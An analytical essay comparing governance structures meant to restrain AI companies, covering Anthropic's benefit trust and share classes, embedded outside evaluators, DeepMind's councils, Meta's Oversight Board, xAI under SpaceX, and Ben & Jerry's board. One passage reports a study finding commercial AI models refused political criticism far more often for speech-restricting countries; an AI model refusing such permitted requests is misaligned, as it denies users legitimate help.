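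Anthropic's listing documents give the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees who object to a release therefore have no veto and mostly have to rely on advice and on the directors they elected. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, instead describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

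The public can do little to make the trustees do their job. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a neglectful trustee, but the LTBT is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Morley and his co-authors name two parties that can enforce it: the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These parties would have the least reason to complain if the trustees ignored a dangerous but profitable model. At OpenAI, a state attorney general can at least take the Foundation to court.

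### The people on the trust and the board

By October 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust, was the only one of the first five trustees who remained. The other three trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month (Kahn, 2026). The fifth seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had become a trustee in January (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer listed as one.

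The company's board now has seven seats. The table shows who held them in October, just before the listing.

| Director | Position | Who elected the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president, who chairs the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | Preferred shareholders |
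| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant | Held by Jay Kreps until May 2026 | The trust |

The trust first had a majority on the board in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan to its fourth seat. It had held the right to elect four directors since February, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic had therefore kept its four-year promise, but the majority lasted only until Kreps resigned in May.

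The trust had given up its board majority by not filling a seat. Four trust-elected directors could outvote the other three, but three could only tie with them. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided an evenly split vote on whether to release a model. He would presumably have had a conflict on a vote to dismiss him, but a tie would still have left him in his job.

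The delay may have had a good reason. The board had taken a year to find the first trustees, and a suitable director has to understand a very large company without having ties to its competitors, suppliers or customers. But the seat was still empty in late October, more than five months after Kreps left and less than a month before the listing.

### The founders' share

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the five-class stock structure that the listing created.

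| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
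| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote covers ordinary shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Even if every public investor voted against one of those directors, the investors would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Selling more Class A shares doesn't change this, because the founders' percentage is fixed.

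Seven people share the Class F vote: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, isn't in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). While all seven remain, any four can direct the whole 50.1%. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the way the Class A holders voted, which leaves the decision to the public investors.

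Unlike the trustees, the founders have a good deal of money at stake, because their ordinary shares pay even though their special share does not. According to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an investor guide, they sold 23.65 million shares in the offering at $83 each, for nearly $2 billion.

Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted from a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Investors who care only about profit can't force the founders out or vote down a costly safety measure. But the founders include the chief executive and president, so the company's managers are now also its controlling shareholders, which is the situation Bebchuk and Hamdani worry about. The trust prevents the founders from choosing the whole board, but three of the seven directors depend on them for their seats.

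Once most of the founders have left and Class F no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. A buyer won't be able to replace all the directors at once, which slows down a takeover. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

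### The president's seat on the nominating committee

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board.

The company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The exemption exists because of the trust's power, but it gives an executive a role in checking the trust. The committee receives notice before the trustees appoint a new trustee, and it can object to the trust's choice for one of the board seats.

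Shivdasani and Yermack's findings about chief executives who help choose directors are relevant to Daniela Amodei's place on the committee, because she is the president and the chief executive's sister. She has only one vote, and she may know better than an outsider what skills the board lacks. But as a board member, she could advise the committee on that without helping to decide.

### Who could disband the trust

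The 2023 rules allowed three ways to change the trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the supermajority route a "failsafe". The company considered the trust an experiment and doubted it would get the design right on the first attempt. It also wanted the trust to become harder to undo as AI grew more powerful, so the required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats.

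Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-generated page, gives the later threshold as 85% of voting power. It also describes an alternative whose conditions included consent from holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock. The page isn't a strong source, but a rising threshold fits what the trust's designers wrote.

If abolishing the trust takes 85% of the votes, anyone with more than 15% could block it. If the founders had 20%, they could protect the trust even if every other shareholder wanted to abolish it, because the others would have only 80%. If the founders had only 10%, the other shareholders could abolish it over their objections. Under the alternative route, if seven founders had equal stakes, six would have to agree, because five would hold only 71% of the founders' stock.

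By September 2026 the override was no longer in Anthropic's charter, as loops found. The charter let shareholders convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which the company hadn't published.

The listing let the founders, who created the trust, block any attempt to override or abolish it by general vote. Everyone else has 49.9% of those votes, too few whether the threshold is a bare majority or 85%. If the old 85% threshold applied to the new general vote, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

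This answers much of the older criticism that investors could abolish the trust whenever it got in their way, but it does so by shifting power to the founders, who run the company. Whether the trust can restrain them depends on how much they can do without its consent.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule it

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, gives the rules for one of the trust's four board seats, which support a narrower version of this claim.

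One of the four is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the choice and send the decision to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

A single seat can decide who controls the board. Suppose the designated director usually votes with the three directors the founders elect, and the trust wants to replace that director with someone tougher. If the nominating committee refuses to approve the removal and the employees vote to keep the director, the founders' side still has four of the seven votes. The trust keeps its Class T share and its other three seats, but it cannot get a majority for anything the founders oppose.

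The founders can't fill that seat on their own, because the trust nominates the candidate. They would need a nominee who was friendlier to them than the trust expected, and both the committee and the employees would have to support that person. The trust can fill its other three seats without this process. Judging by this rule, then, founders and employees can block the trust's choice for the seat that decides its majority, but they have no general power to overrule the trust.

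The protection the employee vote gives the trust depends on how employees would use it. In 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board while they had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's employees could face a similar choice between a popular chief executive and trustees whom few of them have met. But a vote lets employees disagree with their managers without threatening to resign, and some may have joined Anthropic because they take its mission seriously.

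In the inequality V > p × S, the trust's other three directors have little to fear from the founders, because only the trust can remove them. But pleasing the executives could help the designated director survive a removal attempt by the trustees, although annoying the executives wouldn't by itself cost the director the seat.

### The case that the trust is weak

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 article from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic used the trust to reassure people while keeping its details secret. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The title includes "maybe" because outsiders couldn't check whether the trust had any power.

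Morley and his colleagues defended the failsafe as a balance between commitment and flexibility. Fried and Reiter also support an override, because overseers whom nobody can easily remove "could do whatever they wanted", as Fried told Fortune (2026) about an earlier case. These are reasonable arguments for having an override but not for hiding its terms. If investors know they need 85% of the votes, trustees know how far they can go before they risk losing their powers, but everyone else has to guess while the terms are secret.

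The listing brought somewhat more disclosure. According to Zinner, the final prospectus states that trustees appoint each other by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms. Before the listing, loops had asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust to appoint directors in a particular way. Such a commitment could matter as much as an override. For example, the trust could keep all its formal powers but have promised to choose only candidates acceptable to the company.

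Mowshowitz instead complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. When Anthropic announced the trust, it listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the four trustees in October 2026 is known mainly for work on AI safety.

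The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be better qualified to do that than a machine learning researcher. But the directors they have chosen don't supply the missing technical expertise either. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Liddell, a finance executive, and Narasimhan, who runs a drug company. Narasimhan does have experience with products that can kill people and that regulators must approve. A machine learning professor chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, and Christiano is a member.

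A committee can hire experts, but it has to know enough to question them. El Paso's conflicts committee didn't notice when its bank changed the way it compared prices. A safety committee could similarly fail to notice if Anthropic's staff replaced a difficult test with an easier one from one model to the next.

The trust also does little about commercial pressure that doesn't come through votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, before the underwriters bought extra shares. Their Class N stock gives them no general vote, but both supply the company with computing power. Suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes no sign in these terms that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

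About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month. If the board delayed an important model by three months, almost $18 billion would fall due during the delay. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, enough to cover some 20 months of payments at that rate, so it can afford a delay more easily than before. But it also has public shareholders, who will notice a delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. The founders' votes protect directors from a shareholder revolt over a pause, but they don't protect directors if the founders themselves are worried about revenue.

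### What the trust has done so far

The trust's only documented uses of its power are appointments. It has filled vacancies among its own trustees and elected directors, including Narasimhan, whose appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board. The announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't say who had made it, but loops inferred that the trust had, because the other seats were accounted for.

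These appointments are evidence that the trust exercises its rights, but only weak evidence that it restrains the company. An ordinary nominating committee might have picked the same people, since all three of the trust's sitting directors had held top jobs at large companies. The trustees may also have changed decisions through private advice, and Anthropic didn't expect them to intervene in everyday business. One example it gave of their work was making sure that leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, not just to reach the market first. Outsiders might not see that work even if the trustees did it well.

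The trust has one advantage over the independent trustees who hold controlling shares in some funds, because its own trustees have a duty to weigh the interests of the people the company affects. But the trust's trustees gain nothing personally by doing this well, so their motive has to come from conscience and reputation.

### METR's staff inside the company

The trustees' right to information helps only if they know what to ask for. Outside evaluators could find problems that neither the trustees nor the directors had thought of. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. METR is the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic compared the six staff members to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise.

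Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's terms look stronger than the ones Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access has some reason to avoid antagonising the company, much as a bankruptcy director has some reason to avoid antagonising the law firms that bring in the next case. METR's freedom to publish reduces this problem, because Anthropic would have to explain why it had ended access for an evaluator that had just criticised it.

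METR can report a danger, but the decision to stop a release stays with the company and its board. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but not to slowing the development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does the same. If METR's staff found a serious problem that slowing down would solve, the directors would have to decide whether to slow down even if competitors did not.

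## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: oversight bodies created by the company

A trust outside Anthropic has the right to elect most of its directors, but no outsider appoints anyone with authority over safety at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Each is, or belongs to, a company whose founders hold more than half of the shareholder votes, and company insiders decide when a model is safe to release. These three most closely resemble a private fund whose manager owns the general partner.

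### Google DeepMind's councils

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 and merged its other main AI research group into it in 2023. The lab makes the Gemini models. Several internal bodies review its work. The table combines descriptions of them from Google's *Progress Report* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
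|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google's report doesn't name the members | Approves the release of models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | An internal group that chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, chair together | Judges research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, and advises the teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist | Studies extreme risks from future systems and recommends safety measures |
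| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Advises Alphabet's board and management on the long-term effects of AGI |

Google describes only the first of these as approving releases. The Futures Council may include Alphabet directors who don't work for Google, which would give it some independence from management. But the council only makes recommendations, and Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can outvote all other shareholders when those directors stand for re-election.

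DeepMind executives head the two safety councils, so the councils answer to the same bosses as many of the people whose work they review. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed that power was moving to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

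Google can also rewrite the principles that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies. In 2018, after staff protested a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of trying to change the policy.

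OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar contracts, and the deal may have been right. But after Google changed its principles, a council that judges projects against them had much less reason to object. More independent members wouldn't have changed that while Google wrote the rules, much as Boardwalk's independent directors had no say in its buyout.

### The founders' bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to address some of these problems when they sold the company to Google. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and reportedly promised not to put DeepMind's technology to military use. Google never published the names of the board's members.

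The lab's managers later negotiated for a more independent structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so giving up control made no financial sense. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review the lab's work.

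Timing explains much of this. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders could refuse to sell to Google. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but Google owned the company and paid for its computers. Fund investors similarly lose bargaining power once they have committed their money for ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their governance structures before most of their investors' money arrived, so later investors had to accept the terms or try to renegotiate them.

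It's less clear that the founders' plan would have made DeepMind safer. A more independent DeepMind could have refused a military contract that Google wanted. But independence from Google wouldn't have given anyone else authority over DeepMind's managers, and Google could reasonably object to paying for a lab that answered to nobody. To make DeepMind safer, the plan would have needed both protection from Google and outside directors or trustees with real authority over the lab.

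### The council that lasted nine days

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

The eight included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher also named to the council, turned down his seat. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

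The council was dissolved before it had a chance to object to anything, so its end isn't evidence that Google punishes critical overseers. The pressure came from employees, who had no formal role in choosing the members. An outside appointer would have faced the same argument over James, because there is no agreed way to choose people who speak for the public. But the council would have been more likely to survive that argument if Google had needed someone else's consent to dissolve it.

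### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders more power than Google did, but only over narrow questions. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company but controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). So the other shareholders can't elect or remove a director against his wishes. Yet in 2020 the company set up an Oversight Board that can overrule it on whether a particular post stays up.

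Meta chose the Board's first four co-chairs, who then chose the other early members jointly with the company. Meta also appointed the trustees of the trust that pays the Board's costs. The Board has since selected its own new members, though the trustees must formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling, so Meta can't dismiss members for decisions it dislikes.

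According to the Oversight Board, Meta gave the Board's trust $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, all of it irrevocable and reserved for running the Board. In 2024, Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

Meta can still decline to add more. In spring 2026, sources told the newsletter Platformer that the company had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. They cited shifting priorities and budget pressure. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* also reports that Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions, and that the staff expected layoffs.

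In May the Board's co-chair announced that Meta would fund the Board through 2028 and would keep referring difficult cases to it (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The Board didn't disclose the amount, but Reuters put it at $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 commitment.

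The Board kept criticising Meta after that spring, which suggests that fear of losing its funding had not made it timid. In September it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). In October it criticised Meta for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump and about Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

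This counts against the view that a body can't be independent if the company chose its first members and pays its bills. In the inequality V > p × S, p is the added chance that a member loses the seat. Secure terms and irrevocable funding keep p low for each member, even if the whole Board may run out of money in a few years.

But Meta is barely affected when it loses a case and has to restore or delete one post. The Board's advice on general policy could affect the company much more, but that advice isn't binding. The Board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and MediaPost reports that Meta implemented about 75% of them. That is a respectable figure, although it counts a small wording change the same as a major reform, and the Board may avoid proposing things Meta would never accept. When Meta decided in January 2025 to end third-party fact-checking in the United States,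 the Board could only criticise the decision afterwards.

### Why the Board doesn't decide on AI safety

The Board's binding decisions on AI are about posts made with AI. In 2026, for example, it ordered Meta to take down a deepfake video of a local politician in Britain because it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Its cases come from users who appeal Meta's content decisions, or from Meta itself. Nobody can appeal the release of a dangerous model to the Board, since no post is in dispute. Meta could ask the Board for advice on a model's risks, but wouldn't have to follow it.

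The Board has sought a larger role working with AI companies, but Tolomia reports that Meta hasn't moved forward with the idea. In July 2026 the Board released a study of ten commercial AI models from six providers. The models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. The providers don't have to act on the findings.

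Extending the Board's mandate wouldn't be enough. It mostly reviews decisions after Meta has made them, which works fairly well for posts because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. But once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't take the copies back. A safety board would need to see the model before release and have members who understand the tests, in addition to members who understand free speech.

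### xAI and its lost public benefit status

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, briefly had a legal duty to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary business in March 2023, became a benefit corporation that April, and dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. A Nevada benefit corporation is much like a public benefit corporation in Delaware, and xAI's purpose as one was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment".

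The company was still calling itself a Nevada benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI as late as May 2025, a year after the change.

The public probably lost little in practice, if the Nevada duty was as hard for outsiders to enforce as the Delaware one. It did lose the annual benefit reports that Nevada requires, which might have been informative. The episode matters more as evidence of how easily a company can drop such a duty. xAI amended its charter without needing any outsider's consent, whereas OpenAI can't end its memorandum with California unless the state agrees.

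### Who controls xAI now

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired it on February 2, 2026. Musk already controlled both, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear. The AI business became SpaceXAI in July (Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, without giving a date, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*.

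SpaceX has since sold shares to the public, but its share structure leaves Musk in control. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten. SpaceX had 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares in mid-October 2026, according to its quarterly report, so Class B made up 39% of the shares but nearly 87% of the votes. Musk was due to hold about 82.4% of all votes after the offering, according to Fortune (2026), almost all of them through Class B stock, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*.

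The Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk can choose those directors for as long as he has most of the Class B votes. At the October share counts, that would take just over half of the Class B stock, or about 20% of the company, so he could sell much of his stake and still choose most of the board.

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of its board, which was to have nine members (RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*). Only Class B shareholders can vote to remove him from those jobs. In a letter Fortune described in May, pension funds objected that Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself. In 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, "not so much that I can't be overturned".

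Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a "controlled company", so Nasdaq doesn't require most of its directors to be independent. But at SpaceX the chief executive, not a trust, elects most of the board. Even a director with no other tie to Musk would depend on him for re-election, so p in the inequality could be high for a director who tried to delay a new version of Grok.

Investors could read all this in the prospectus and pay less for the shares if they disliked it. That's a fair answer to investors who complain, and private fund managers give their investors the same one. It doesn't help people whom an unsafe model might harm, because they weren't party to the sale.

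### The case for keeping oversight inside

The companies' best argument is that insiders know more about the systems. Tom Lue, DeepMind's general counsel, told Semafor, "We are at the forefront of the capabilities development", and concluded that the lab had to lead on safety too (*Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, knows far more about its systems than a part-time outsider could. A council of working scientists is less likely to overlook a crucial report than Weavering's directors were, and it can ask for another test the same day.

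Google also brings in outside testers. Google DeepMind (2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that examined Gemini 3, and Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access. These testers make it harder for an internal council to overlook a problem, but Google still decides whether to release the model.

But insiders are also closer to the commercial pressure. By August 2026, Google had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Nolan, whose sources at DeepMind blamed a failure to prioritise coding. If someone on the Launch Review forum had then wanted another month for safety tests, they would have been asking for more delay from colleagues who were already late and from a chief executive who was reorganising the lab. Google was also giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses, which increase S, what a person stands to lose by objecting.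 Nothing suggests that anyone at Google suppressed a concern, but the forum's proceedings aren't public, so outsiders couldn't easily tell.

An oversight body can draw on a company's experts without being under the company's control. OpenAI's safety committee has an outside chair and can halt a release. Google could keep its own experts and give their findings to a similar committee.

Defenders of internal councils can add that ordinary boards, regulators and courts also act as checks on these companies. The boards are a weak check, since the founders control the votes. Regulators could do more, and Legg told Axios that the technology "can and should be regulated" (Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025)). Rules that apply to every developer would also put a careful developer at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors would have to be careful too.

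Courts are already hearing complaints about xAI. A former engineer sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him after he raised safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). Civil rights and environmental groups are suing over gas turbines that power its data centre near Memphis, which they say the company ran without the necessary permits. The US Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss that case on national security grounds, according to coverage by the critical news site Techdirt (*xai*).

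Both lawsuits depend on a legal right that the company may have violated. An employee can sue over a dismissal, and people who breathe the exhaust can sue under clean air law. Someone who thinks the next model is too dangerous to release usually has no such claim, and by the time the model has hurt them, it is too late to stop the release.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose legally requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would at least make some directors responsible for safety and make it harder to leave them uninformed. But at a company like SpaceX, Musk could choose most of the directors eligible to serve on the committee, unless the law also prevented this.

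## Ben & Jerry's: an independent board that fought its owner

At SpaceX, Musk can choose most of the directors whose job is to oversee him. By contrast, for about 25 years the owner of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's could neither choose nor dismiss a majority of its board. In 2021 those independent directors took a stand that hurt the owner and set back their own goal. This is the strongest case against the idea that overseers should be independent of the people they restrain.

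### The board that Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it partly to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought it the following year. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to leave the company's social mission to an independent board.

Fried and Reiter set out the terms from the deal documents. The board had eleven seats. Unilever appointed two directors, and the other nine were independent and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independents asked it to. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, called the arrangement perpetual and said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The former directors quote him in a court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum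 of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing its ingredients, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if they reasonably thought it would damage the brand. Unilever kept all other powers, including control of finances and operations. Although the directors' seats were very secure, no employees reported to them, because Unilever appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff.

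For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. They say they saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, which the chief executive wanted to close in 2008, and resisted attempts to use cheaper ingredients.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and sold it both there and in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Israeli law doesn't let a company refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger couldn't stop selling in the settlements and keep selling in Israel.

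On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It added that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", a sentence the chief executive had inserted against the directors' wishes. The directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted over Unilever's objections, but the directors say in their brief that Unilever supported the decision at first.

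At least six American states with laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, as did some Israeli consumers and Unilever shareholders. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the business in Israel and the West Bank for good, with the right to use the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. He therefore no longer had to renew a licence, which had required Ben & Jerry's consent.

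The directors hadn't agreed to this, and they sued Unilever. Their settlement that December left the sales in place, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could reject her choices only on reasonable grounds. Under a later amendment, Unilever also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

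Unilever refused the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about the war in Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump and pushing out a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

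### How the directors lost their seats

Greenfield quit the company in September 2025, saying that Unilever had stifled its independence (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits*). That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026).

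Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years. The limit counted years they had already served, so Mittal and two others had to leave. Magnum also told directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independents left rather than sign. By late January 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

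The directors call this a purge and argue in their brief that Magnum removed them without the majority request that the 2000 agreement requires. Unilever responds that its decisions followed that agreement and the company's other governing documents (BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)).

Mittal has also sued for defamation. She says Unilever threatened that, unless she left quietly, it would tell the public she was leaving over financial misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). Magnum accuses her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

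On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the main lawsuit and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the judge read the 2000 agreement to mean that the directors can't sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new rules on who may serve on the board and sue over missed payments.

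The directors had warned that this reading would leave Unilever to police itself, which seems a fair description of the practical result. If only Ben & Jerry's can enforce the promise, and Magnum controls Ben & Jerry's, Magnum is unlikely to have it enforced. El Paso's investors lost their award in a similar way, after one company took over both sides of the dispute.

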